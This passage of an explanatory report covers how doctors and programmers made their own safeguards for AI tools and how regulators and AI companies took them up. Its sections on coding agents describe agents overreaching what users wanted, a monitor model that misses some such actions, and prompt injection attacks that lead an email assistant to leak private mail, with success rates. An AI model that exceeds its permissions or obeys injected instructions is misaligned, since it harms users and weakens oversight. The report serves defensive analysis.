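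Sendak and colleagues had expected both kinds of reader. They wrote the label for clinicians but also wanted a hospital body to approve each model and its label, much as a pharmacy committee oversees the use of medicines. They quoted the philosopher Onora O'Neill's warning that publishing information is easy, but ensuring the right people can find, understand and assess it is hard. HTI-1 made vendors publish the information but left hospitals to make it useful, and neither the office nor its critics had measured how many hospitals did so.

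### The final rule

The office released the final version of HTI-5 on 26 October 2026. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reported that it had scaled back its proposal considerably. It removed 14 criteria instead of 34, revised seven, and put off decisions on information blocking, meaning practices that obstruct access to patients' records, according to Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. It kept basic privacy and security requirements that it had planned to drop, but still removed the requirement for the cards.

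ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) makes most of the changes effective 60 days after publication. For the cards, that date is 28 December 2026, and vendors must keep supplying them until then.

According to Nonalgorithmic, the office acknowledged that transparency was valuable but repeated that clinicians rarely opened the cards. It added that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. The office also argued that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

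Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, lists the paragraphs that the office deleted. They include all the provisions on source attributes, so the rule no longer requires even the four basic facts that software had to give before HTI-1. The repeal also removes the risk management requirement. The $1.55 billion in the headline is the department's estimate of savings from all the rule's changes, so it does not show what the cards cost.

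Vendors were pleased with the rule overall. The EHR Association (2026), which represents them, welcomed the adoption of several of its recommendations but did not mention the cards in its statement.

The office's reliance on other regulators leaves gaps. Many decision-support tools inside record software fall outside the FDA's review of devices, as Nonalgorithmic points out. The discrimination rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their tools use factors such as race or sex, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. In its 2024 leaflet, the office presented the source attributes as a way to help clinicians comply with that rule. Hospitals will still have to comply, but they will no longer be guaranteed access to information that would help them do so.

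### Contracts and the Coalition for Health AI card

Hospitals can still ask for the information. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into purchase agreements and to require a new set with every model update. A contract could also improve on the rule by requiring results from the hospital's own patients, or by letting the hospital end the agreement if performance falls below an agreed level.

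The difficulty is bargaining power. Three companies, Epic, Oracle and MEDITECH, supply most of the record systems in American hospitals, according to the office's proposal. A large university hospital may be able to insist on a term that a rural hospital with one IT manager wouldn't think to ask for. HTI-1 gave both the same 31 attributes. Contracts are also usually private, so one hospital can't learn from what a vendor disclosed to another.

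The main voluntary replacement is a model card from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit group of health systems and technology companies that Duke helped to found. CHAI published a draft in late 2024, designed to match the HTI-1 requirements. The developer fills in the tool's intended use and users, known risks and limits, funding, and measures of usefulness, fairness and safety. A shared format saves hospitals from writing their own questionnaires and vendors from answering a different one for each customer.

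HTI-1 gave vendors a strong reason to fill in such a card because they needed the same facts for certification. After 28 December, they will have to decide whether customers want it enough to justify the work. Vendors with good results have an incentive to publish them, and hospitals could treat a missing card as a warning, but that works only if enough hospitals refuse to buy without one.

Some cards will probably survive for a while because vendors have already built them. The office predicted that vendors would keep other functions it proposed to drop, because customers used them, but it made no such prediction for the cards. An existing card becomes less accurate each time the vendor changes the model, and after 28 December the certification rules will no longer require anyone to update it.

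## Clinicians' own rules for chatbots and AI scribes

The American model cards did not cover general chatbots, which more and more doctors were using. The best series of figures comes from Britain, where Charlotte Blease of Uppsala University and her colleagues survey about 1,000 general practitioners (GPs) a year through the website Doctors.net.uk. In February 2024, 20% of 1,006 GPs had used generative AI in clinical practice (Kharko, Locher and colleagues, 2025, *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*). In January 2025, 25% of 1,005 had done so (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025, *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*), and a year later, 52% of 1,004 had (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026, *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession*).

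GPs who answer online surveys for a £7.50 voucher may be keener on technology than most, so the rise is more reliable than the level. But the rise may be partly due to changes in the questionnaire. Unlike the 2025 version, the 2026 version named the AI scribe Heidi Health and listed live note-taking among the uses. Some GPs who used only a scribe may not have thought of it as generative AI until they saw it listed.

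### Tools without training

In the January 2025 survey, 95% of the GPs had received no training in generative AI from their employer, and 85% said their employer had not encouraged them to use it. Only 3% said their employer had prohibited it.

The 35 GPs whose employers had banned AI tools were more likely than others to have used them, which Blease and colleagues find worrying. But the survey asked whether doctors had ever used the tools, so some of the 35 may have stopped when the ban began. Some employers may also have imposed a ban because they noticed people using AI.

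Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?*, a separate survey of 2,108 GPs in 2025, found that 13% of GPs used only AI tools that their practice provided, 11% used only tools they had found themselves, and 4% used both. So more than half of the AI users had found at least one tool themselves. Some of this was probably shadow use, meaning use without the employer's approval or knowledge, although a practice may know about a tool it did not provide. GPs in focus groups said that some of the local boards that plan NHS care forbade all AI, while others encouraged pilots.

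### Rules for chatbots

Doctors worked out their own precautions without training. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, commissioned in-depth interviews with doctors who had used AI in the previous year. According to the GMC's *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine*, they recognised the risks but felt confident managing them. Their confidence does not establish which errors each precaution can catch.

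The most familiar rule is to leave out anything that identifies the patient, so that neither the AI company nor anyone who obtains its records can tell who the patient is. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) analysed written answers from 357 doctors who used AI at work in the winter of 2023–24. One doctor described entering "de-identified" history, examination findings and test results into ChatGPT, which suggested possible diagnoses.

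As with the pseudonym ledger, the details that remain can still identify someone. In *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* (2025), Moëll and Sand Aronsson imagine a specialist who pastes a rare combination of symptoms, test results and hints about the patient's background into a chatbot. Several of the Swedish doctors used ChatGPT for rare conditions, where another opinion is most useful but the patient is also easiest to recognise.

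Another rule is to ask only questions whose answers the doctor can check, which guards against hallucinations. Respondents to a survey in *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) dealt with hallucinations by comparing answers with other sources and asking colleagues. As in newsrooms, the time needed for checking varies. A GP can check a referral letter in a minute, but may need an hour to check a suggested diagnosis of an unfamiliar disease.

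Doctors at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota may have learned this by experience. In January and February 2026 a hospital medicine division there offered its clinicians a business version of ChatGPT. Souaid, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine*, surveyed them near the start and at the end. At first 11 of 20 respondents used it for clinical reasoning, but only five of 17 did at the end, when documents and summaries had become the most common use. Several preferred tools that link to evidence, such as OpenEvidence, for high-stakes questions, and one wrote of needing to "double and triple check" the work.

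The numbers are so small that the shift could be chance, and because the surveys were anonymous, nobody can tell whether any individual changed their habits. If the shift was real, it is an example of a safeguard that means giving up one use of AI.

Some doctors also reach their own view before consulting the tool. The Swedish doctors described ChatGPT as a second opinion, which implies that they already had a first, and a Mayo respondent valued it for finding gaps in their logic. Forming a view first is meant to prevent anchoring, in which an early suggestion biases later judgement. In another of Moëll and Sand Aronsson's invented cases, a junior doctor asks a chatbot about a patient with unusual chest pain. The chatbot ranks muscle pain and anxiety as the most likely causes, so the doctor delays the blood test that would have revealed a heart attack.

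Experiments with X-ray images suggest that the danger is real. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in Germany gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists got about 80% of the cases right when the rating was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced got only 46% right when the rating was wrong.

Deciding first reduces the AI's influence on a doctor, but it has drawbacks. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays, some of whom recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's. Those who did were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague when they and the AI disagreed. The rule therefore protects a doctor best when the doctor is better than the tool, which is becoming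 less certain.

### Asking the patient

AI scribes raise a further problem because they also record the patient. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 141 of 1,003 GPs were using one in August 2025, and that 63% of these users routinely asked for the patient's consent. Asking is meant to avoid recording patients who would object, and it also lets patients decide what to say while the software is listening. Most of the GPs who asked said that no more than one patient in ten declined.

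One GP saw no need to ask patients for consent to use an AI scribe, because doctors had never sought consent to dictate referral letters into a Dictaphone. But a Dictaphone records only the doctor, after the patient has left. Another GP relied on notices around the practice and on the consulting room doors and desks, but these don't inform patients who can't read them.

### Whether doctors catch a scribe's mistakes

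Reading the note before signing it matters most, because other clinicians will act on it. Moëll and Sand Aronsson imagine a hurried hospital doctor who skims an AI-written discharge summary. The summary lists a drug that the hospital had stopped, the patient's GP continues it, and the patient is readmitted.

An AI scribe turns sound into text and then reshapes the text into a draft note. The draft is therefore not a direct record of what people said, as Kuhn (2026) explains in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*. The software can transcribe a word wrongly, or transcribe the conversation correctly and summarise it badly. Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, mention clinicians' reports of scribes confusing "did" with "did not".

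Of the 141 scribe users in the August survey, 32% found errors often or always, and 57% corrected errors often or almost always. Fourteen per cent rated the errors as significant to critical. But doctors can only report the errors they notice, so a low figure could mean either that the scribe makes few errors or that doctors read its notes carelessly.

Comparing notes with a transcript avoids this problem. In 2025 Elham Asgari and colleagues, some of whom worked for the scribe company Tortus, published a test in which doctors checked 450 AI-written notes sentence by sentence. They found something invented in 191 of 12,999 sentences, or 1.5%, and judged 84 of these serious enough to affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. That is about one serious invention for every five notes, although the team was testing different prompts, and some did much better than others.

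The software had also left out 3.5% of the sentences in the transcripts that belonged in the notes. Omissions are harder to catch by reading, because the doctor has to remember what is missing. A GP may manage this five minutes after seeing the patient, but may not when signing the whole day's notes in the evening.

A 2025 simulation by Joshua Biro and colleagues in the United States tested how well doctors catch errors in AI-written replies to patients' messages, rather than in consultation notes. Twenty primary care doctors reviewed drafts, four of which contained deliberate errors. On average they missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. The doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits.

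The patients were fictional, so the doctors may have been less careful than usual. Unlike a doctor reading a scribe's note, they also had no memory of a conversation to compare with the draft. Even so, the result is poor for a safeguard that is supposed to make up for every other failure.

Reading the notes also becomes less effective as the software improves. It takes as long as before but turns up fewer errors, and each correct note gives the doctor more reason to skim the next one. Rare errors are also harder to see, even for someone who is trying. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

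A better scribe can still be safer overall. If doctors missed errors in notes as often as Wolfe's volunteers missed targets in pictures, they would leave three or four errors uncorrected per 100 notes from a scribe that made an error in half of its notes, but only 0.3 per 100 from one that made an error in 1% of them. The danger is that doctors carry habits from easy consultations into difficult ones. In the August survey, 38% of users saw more errors when several people were in the room, 35% when the patient had a complex history and 31% when the patient's first language was not English. Blease and colleagues suggest extra checking in such cases, or sometimes switching the scribe off.

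Extra checking takes up time that doctors hoped to save. Derksen and colleagues cite studies, mostly American, in which scribes saved up to 20 minutes of record-keeping a day. About two-thirds of the scribe users in the August survey saw more than 25 patients a day. For a GP who sees 30, saving 20 minutes a day means saving 40 seconds per patient, so spending an extra 40 seconds checking each note would cancel the saving.

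### From personal rules to approved products

NHS England published its national guidance on scribes, *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (2025), on 27 April 2025. The guidance was mainly for managers. According to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025), organisations were to appoint a clinical safety officer, identify the main risks and assess the effect on data protection. They also had to complete the paperwork for DCB0160, the NHS standard for managing clinical risk when an organisation introduces health software.

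Many GPs had started using AI scribes without waiting for their organisation. In June 2025 NHS England wrote to tell them to stop using scribes that did not meet its standards on data and patient safety. The letter, which Derksen and colleagues describe, reminded GPs that they or their practices were liable. Professional bodies then advised doctors to use a scribe only if its maker had registered it as a medical device and someone had assessed its clinical safety and data protection.

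The letter seems to have stopped few people. Derksen and colleagues surveyed 598 GPs, of whom 240 were using a scribe and 136 had stopped using one. Only 12 of the 136 gave an official request to stop as a reason, while 44 mentioned a lack of support from their practice. However, the letter did not ask everyone to give up scribes, and the survey does not show how many GPs switched to a product that met the standards. The sample was younger and more male than the profession, which may help explain why 40% of it used scribes, compared with 14% in the August survey.

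NHS England has since set up a registry of scribe suppliers and revised its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* to match. It tells staff, in *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, to check that their organisation has approved a product before they use it.

| Doctors' rule | What became of it |
| --- | --- |
| Leave out the patient's identity | For scribes, product approval and a data protection assessment replaced it |
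| Ask only what you can check | National scribe guidance does not settle it for chatbots |
| Form your own view first | National scribe guidance does not settle it for chatbots |
| Read the note before signing | It survives, because the doctor or practice remains liable |
| Ask for consent | NHS England requires openness, but not explicit consent for individual care |

Doctors can delete a patient's name from a chatbot prompt, but not from a consultation that an AI scribe is transcribing. Scribes therefore needed a rule about which product to trust instead of one about what to enter. An approved list suits this purpose because a GP can't inspect a company's servers or test its software on hundreds of consultations. The GPs in Derksen's survey were using 34 different scribes, and the researchers report that only a handful of companies had met NHS standards on their own initiative.

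The change on consent came in April 2026, in guidance that NHS England wrote with input from the privacy regulator, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026). The new approach is easier for a busy practice than asking every patient, and it is closer to what the GP with notices on the doors was doing. But it is weaker than what most scribe users were already doing. Official guidance can therefore lower a standard that careful practitioners had set for themselves, although GPs can still ask each patient.

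Officials have given the rules for chatbots much less attention. In the January 2026 survey, 28% of the GPs who used generative AI did so for possible diagnoses. The share was 47% among locums, who fill in at different practices, and 21% among partners, who own theirs. A locum may have no familiar colleague to ask or leave before learning the local policy. Until there is national guidance, Nuffield Trust wants practices to write their own protocols on consent, approved tools and reporting harm, and to discuss AI use openly.

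### Regulators or doctors first

Many GPs want the authorities to go further. In *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work*, the Royal College of General Practitioners called for consistent national policy and regulation. Even among the GPs in the Nuffield Trust survey who had chosen their own AI tools, 74% worried about the lack of regulatory oversight. Their case is partly about fairness, because if every practice has to assess its own tools, patients' safety will depend on whether their GP has the time and knowledge to do it.

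In an essay for King's College London, the legal philosopher Sylvie Delacroix argues that doctors should experiment with AI tools now rather than put regulation first. She accepts that doctors need regulation but expects it to arrive after commercial pressure has determined how the tools work. She wants the experiments to include how the tools express uncertainty and which information they put first. She describes a real GP, whom she calls Emily, with a nagging feeling that she had overlooked something in a consultation. Emily talked it through with ChatGPT on the way home, worked out what was bothering her and felt more confident.

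The example shows why a doctor might want such a tool, but not that it made Emily a safer doctor. Feeling more confident is an improvement only if she hadn't overlooked anything, and readers can't tell from the essay whether she had. She had at least seen the patient and formed a suspicion before she consulted the chatbot.

Moëll and Sand Aronsson take a position between the two, borrowed from public health programmes such as needle exchanges. They think a ban would lead clinicians to hide their AI use, and would rather teach safer habits and provide approved tools. Petersson and colleagues similarly recommend supervised places for doctors to experiment. Both proposals would let a hospital see how its doctors use AI, which it needs to know before it can write a sensible rule.

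Regulators should probably set the first rules on anything a doctor can't check, such as where a company stores recordings. Doctors know more about what belongs in a note. One GP in the August survey complained that scribes' notes "don’t capture the uncertainty and art of general practice". If a doctor says "probably viral, but I'm not sure", a scribe that meets every data protection standard could still write "viral infection", and the next doctor to read the note may stop looking for other causes.

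Delacroix is also right that timing matters. In Derksen's survey, 63% of current users had chosen their scribe at least partly on a colleague's recommendation, so companies had reason to please individual GPs. They will have less reason once the NHS buys for everyone, and NHS England is already planning "assured, standardised services" across the country. But colleagues' recommendations helped scribes spread before most makers had shown that their products met the safety standards.

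## How AI companies have built users' safeguards into products

AI companies can turn a user's precaution into a button or a default setting without permission from a court, a regulator or a professional body. The companies tend to hear about programmers' precautions first, because the people who build AI coding tools also use them all day.

### Plan mode

A coding agent is an AI model that can read and change files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic released one, Claude Code, in February 2025. Some users made a habit of telling it to plan a change but not write any code yet, which let them catch a bad idea before the agent implemented it.

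Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, saw these requests in users' comments on the code-sharing site GitHub and in Anthropic's internal feedback channel. He wrote plan mode in response, in about half an hour one Sunday night, and released it the next morning. He told the story on a Y Combinator podcast in February 2026, and Versolexis has a machine transcript of the episode. He did not give dates for the requests or the release, but plan mode was available by December 2025.

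Cherny also credits users for CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent. In late 2024, colleagues testing an early version of the agent had begun writing notes for themselves and having the model read them. The file can also serve as a safeguard. When Cherny sees a preventable mistake in a colleague's code, he now tells Claude to add a warning to the team's file.

Ronacher (2025), a programmer who examined how plan mode works, found that it repeatedly reminds the agent that it is in read-only mode but does not remove its tools for changing files. Plan mode is therefore a weaker barrier than it looks, and much the same as the request users were typing by hand.

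Asking users to approve a plan may get them to check more carefully than asking them to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval, but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Plans may need more correction than commands, but they also give users something worth reading while it is still easy to change course.

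A company can also remove a check that users rely on. Anthropic shortened Claude Code's display so that it no longer named each file the agent read. Its reason was that the agent now rarely went off course. After users complained on GitHub, Anthropic added a setting to restore the details. Cherny expects plan mode to have "a limited lifespan" too, because better models will stop and plan when they need to.

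### Containers and sandboxes

Some programmers run coding agents inside a container, a sealed-off environment that holds a program and only the files it needs. If the agent deletes files by mistake, it can delete only those in the container. Nobody seems to have recorded when programmers began doing this with agents. Anthropic provides a ready-made container for running Claude Code unattended. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) warns against switching off the agent's permission checks outside an isolated environment.

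In October 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, which uses security features of the computer's own operating system to set two limits:

- The agent can change files only in the folder it is working in.
- The agent can connect only to internet addresses that the user has approved.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that the limits on an agent's file and network access depend on each other. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out passwords it found on the computer, and an agent that could change any file might be able to remove the network limit. The limits also apply to any other program the agent starts.

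Anthropic offers the sandbox as a way to avoid the work of managing a container. The sandbox resembles users' containers, but Anthropic does not say that they gave it the idea. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has a sandbox setting, according to slides from UT Austin. The slides distinguish what an agent can access from when it must ask permission, and advise programmers to decide both in advance instead of clicking through requests.

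The sandbox is easier to use than a container but restricts the agent somewhat less. By default, the agent can read files outside its folder, while in a container it can read only what the user has put there. The user can also approve a request to run a command outside the sandbox, so the protection still depends partly on the user reading the request.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox cut permission requests by 84%. This measures convenience, and Anthropic gives no matching figure for accidents prevented. Fewer requests could still make people safer, because users were approving about 93% of requests and paying less attention to each one as the number grew.

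People who aren't programmers are less likely to build a container or to understand the command they are approving. Anthropic's engineers noticed such people struggling to install Claude Code anyway. One used it to monitor tomato plants, and another to recover wedding photos from a damaged drive. Cherny says these users prompted Anthropic to make Claude Cowork, a version for general office work. Even users who don't know they need isolation get it, because Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a separate computer simulated in software. The virtual machine can reach only the folders the user chooses, until the user connects other services.

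### Automatic approval of an agent's actions

Anthropic next replaced a safeguard that users had stopped taking seriously. Claude Code originally asked permission every time before running a command or changing a file. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began with these checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or told the agent to stop asking about commands.

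Claude Code's auto mode has a second AI model judge risky actions in the user's place. It became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the second model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

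Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command by giving 1,053 paid testers a coding task set up for the study. The researchers replaced one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would not run even if approved. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

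The testers were not risking their own projects, so programmers at work may be more careful. The study also came from the company that sells auto mode. The decline over the session is more credible because it fits other evidence that people overlook rare dangers after a long run of harmless cases. Asking permission for each action therefore looks like a poor safeguard for anyone who has to answer dozens of requests a day.

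Automatic approval isn't necessarily safer than review by an attentive person. In an earlier test, the system let through about nine (17%) of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. In most of these cases, it detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic said then that careful reviewers might lose some safety by switching to automatic approval, and the company still recommends reviewing high-stakes changes by hand.

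Experienced users seem to have found their own way of supervising agents, which is to watch the direction of the work instead of judging each step. In Anthropic's usage data, they approve actions automatically about twice as often as beginners, but also interrupt the agent more often. This method requires the skill to notice when an agent is straying from the task, and it becomes harder when someone runs several agents at once.

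### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison named prompt injection. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, published in June, Willison (2025) advised users to avoid its worst effects by never letting one agent combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out.

Willison addressed users because they were increasingly connecting tools from different companies. Each company can fix its own product, but none controls how users combine them. He was also sceptical of filters claimed to catch 95% of attacks. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

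Four months later, on 31 October, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) repeated the rule as advice to developers. It names Willison's trifecta as an inspiration, along with a similarly named policy for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of the three properties in one session. If a task needs all three, the agent should work under human supervision or another reliable check. Meta also broadened the third property to include changing things, such as making a booking, because an agent can do harm without sending any data out.

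Meta's main example is an email assistant that reads new messages, looks things up in old ones and sends replies. It has all three properties, so a hostile message could lead it to leak private correspondence. The developer can remove any one of them:

| Limit on the assistant | How it prevents the leak | What the user gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It reads messages only from trusted senders | The hostile message never reaches it | Help with mail from strangers |
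| It has no access to real private mail | It has nothing valuable to leak | Replies that draw on past messages |
| It writes only to trusted people, or a person approves each draft | The information can't get out unnoticed | Speed, or replies to new contacts |

The leak can happen only if all three properties are present, so removing one prevents it even if the hostile message fools the model completely. A filter works only if it detects the message. Newsrooms also rely on removing a necessary condition when reporters open leaked files on an air-gapped computer, which has no connection.

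Having a person approve each draft is the weakest option, because people get used to clicking "approve". Meta acknowledges that a user might confirm a warning blindly. It also points out that its rule does not address hallucinations or an agent's ordinary mistakes, and it reports no measurements of how well the rule works in practice.

Meta presented the rule as a stopgap until models could reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, and models have since improved. In a 2026 test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, attempts against Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. But the attacks in that test had been tuned against an older model. In a different test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1%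 of the time with one attempt and 5% to 6% of the time with 100 attempts that adapted to its responses. Limits on what an agent can reach are therefore still useful against persistent attackers.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, resembles the safeguard in the third row of the table. It restricts the outgoing connections through which stolen information could leave. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls* dates it to February 2026 for enterprise customers and early June for personal accounts. Willison (2026) welcomed it and explained it in terms of his trifecta, but OpenAI does not appear to have credited him.

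Hidden instructions can still reach ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode and distort its answers. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Millions of Eligible Users* reports that OpenAI says the setting "does not guarantee that data exfiltration cannot happen". The setting is optional, so it mainly protects people who already know about the danger.

### Junior developers who delegate only what they can check

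Some safeguards are difficult to build into a product because they depend on what the user knows. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (Bastos and Ribeiro, 2026), 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil described how they decided whether to give a task to AI. Being able to check the result mattered more to them than deadlines or difficulty. One junior engineer said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do".

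The developers generally let AI write web page layouts, routine database operations and automated tests. They handled decisions about a system's overall design themselves, along with the business rules for how a client's operations should work. Doctors who ask a chatbot only questions whose answers they can check follow a similar rule. Eight of the 13 developers worked at companies that allowed AI but gave no training in it, so most probably developed the rule without much help.

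Two of them had broken it. One used AI to connect a program to Google Maps without understanding the subject, asked a colleague to review the code and still felt uneasy. The other let AI write a business rule for a financial project without knowing the rule. The client noticed the error, and the team had to undo operations.

Bastos and Ribeiro recruited mainly through personal contacts and relied on participants' descriptions of themselves, which may be too favorable. Nearly all the participants thought AI made people dependent, but nearly all denied that it had happened to them. Someone who overestimates their knowledge can sincerely follow the rule and still delegate work they can't check.

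The rule may also become harder to follow because junior developers learn to judge code partly by writing it, and AI now writes much of their code. Some compensate by doing exercises without AI or by refusing to use any function they don't understand.

A sandbox would not have caught the faulty business rule, because the agent did nothing outside its permitted folder. Plan mode helps only if the user understands the plan. A tool could ask users to explain how they will check the result, but it can't reliably determine whether they are able to do so.

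### Privacy settings and what they leave to trust

By 2023, people had their own ways of keeping confidential information out of chatbots. The Kenyan sales lead, for example, was leaving monthly figures out of ChatGPT. AI companies now sell several options that let users be less careful about what they share.

| Feature | What it promises | What it leaves to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temporary chat | The chat does not appear in the user's history or help train models, and the provider deletes it after a set time | That the provider deletes its copy and no court stops it |
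| Opting out of training | The provider does not train future models on the user's chats | That staff, thieves and courts leave the stored chats alone |
| Zero-retention contract | The provider keeps nothing once it has answered | That its servers work as the contract says |
| Separate space for health data | Health chats stay apart from other chats and do not train models | That the barrier holds, since one company runs both sides |
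| Employer's internal chatbot | Prompts do not leak outside the employer | That the employer secures the prompts and does not misuse them |

OpenAI let ChatGPT users opt out of having their chats used for training in April 2023. It added temporary chats in early 2024 and a separate health space, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026. It has also offered zero data retention to approved business customers since 2023. None of these features is documented as coming from users' habits. The training opt-out resembles the practice of withholding information, but OpenAI introduced it less than a month after Italy's privacy regulator ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, so pressure from regulators is at least as likely an explanation.

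The settings are also easy to confuse. Turning on Lockdown Mode does not change whether OpenAI may use a conversation to improve its models, as Tech Edition's *OpenAI introduces Lockdown Mode to strengthen protection against prompt injection attacks* points out, though the name sounds like a general privacy switch. A doctor who wants protection against prompt injection and also wants to keep conversations from being used to improve models has to find two separate settings.

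A zero-retention contract is the strongest promise an AI company makes, but the company's computers still have to read the prompt to answer it. Customers usually can't inspect those computers, so they depend on audits and on being able to sue if the company breaks the contract.

ChatGPT Health applies something like a workflow air-gap inside a single service. Users can connect their medical records to it, and OpenAI says that information from the health space does not flow back into ordinary chats. This prevents an embarrassing diagnosis from turning up in a conversation about holiday plans, but OpenAI still receives the diagnosis.

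Employers can avoid some of these risks by running their own chatbot. For *Controlling Context* (2025), Moss, Watkins and colleagues interviewed 17 people at a multinational chipmaker, including heavy users of its internal tools. The tools used the same kind of model as public chatbots but ran on secure servers, so engineers could include proprietary designs in their prompts. Some of the tools could also draw on the company's documents.

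These engineers worried less about wrong answers than the researchers had expected, because chip design already involved so much checking. They had more trouble getting a general-purpose tool to take account of their particular project. Secure servers help because engineers can paste in the real specification without removing the details that would make the answer useful, but the engineers give up some privacy from their employer.

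With a pseudonym ledger, the user replaces real names before sending the text and keeps the list that matches them to the pseudonyms, so the provider can't leak the names even if it breaks its promises. A zero-retention contract covers all the text, but only if the provider honors it. A lawyer with a sensitive file could use both.

### What AI companies ask practitioners

AI companies also consult professionals directly, mostly about the quality of answers. In May 2025, OpenAI published HealthBench, a test that uses 5,000 health conversations. A group of 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped to write its 48,562 marking criteria, each of which describes something that a good answer should include or avoid. A criterion might award points for telling the user to call an ambulance, or deduct them for sounding certain when the evidence is weak. An AI model then marks other models'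 answers against these criteria.

The marking scheme captures a good deal of medical judgement. Some criteria reward a model for asking about missing details, as a careful doctor would. But the scheme marks only answers, so it does not cover what doctors do before and after they use the tool, such as removing the patient's name, forming a diagnosis first or reading the draft note twice.

AI companies do learn about working habits through other channels, such as Anthropic's published interviews with professionals. Cherny sometimes walks around the office to watch how colleagues use Claude Code. By June 2026 the agent had begun suggesting features itself after scanning GitHub, Twitter and Slack, according to Fortune (2026).

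These informal channels favour people who resemble the companies' own staff. A programmer with a complaint can post it where Anthropic's engineers will read it the same day. A hospital doctor is unlikely to describe a precaution on GitHub, and may not want their employer to know they use a chatbot.

Willison reports that Anthropic also tries new Claude Code features on its employees and releases only those that they keep using. This is a sensible way to find useful features, but employees could abandon a safeguard against rare accidents even if it works, because it takes a little time every day and may not visibly help anyone for months.

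Usage data have a similar gap. Anthropic can count how often people approve a command or reject a plan, because they do it inside the product, but its logs don't record when a reporter decides not to upload a source's file or a junior developer writes a business rule by hand.
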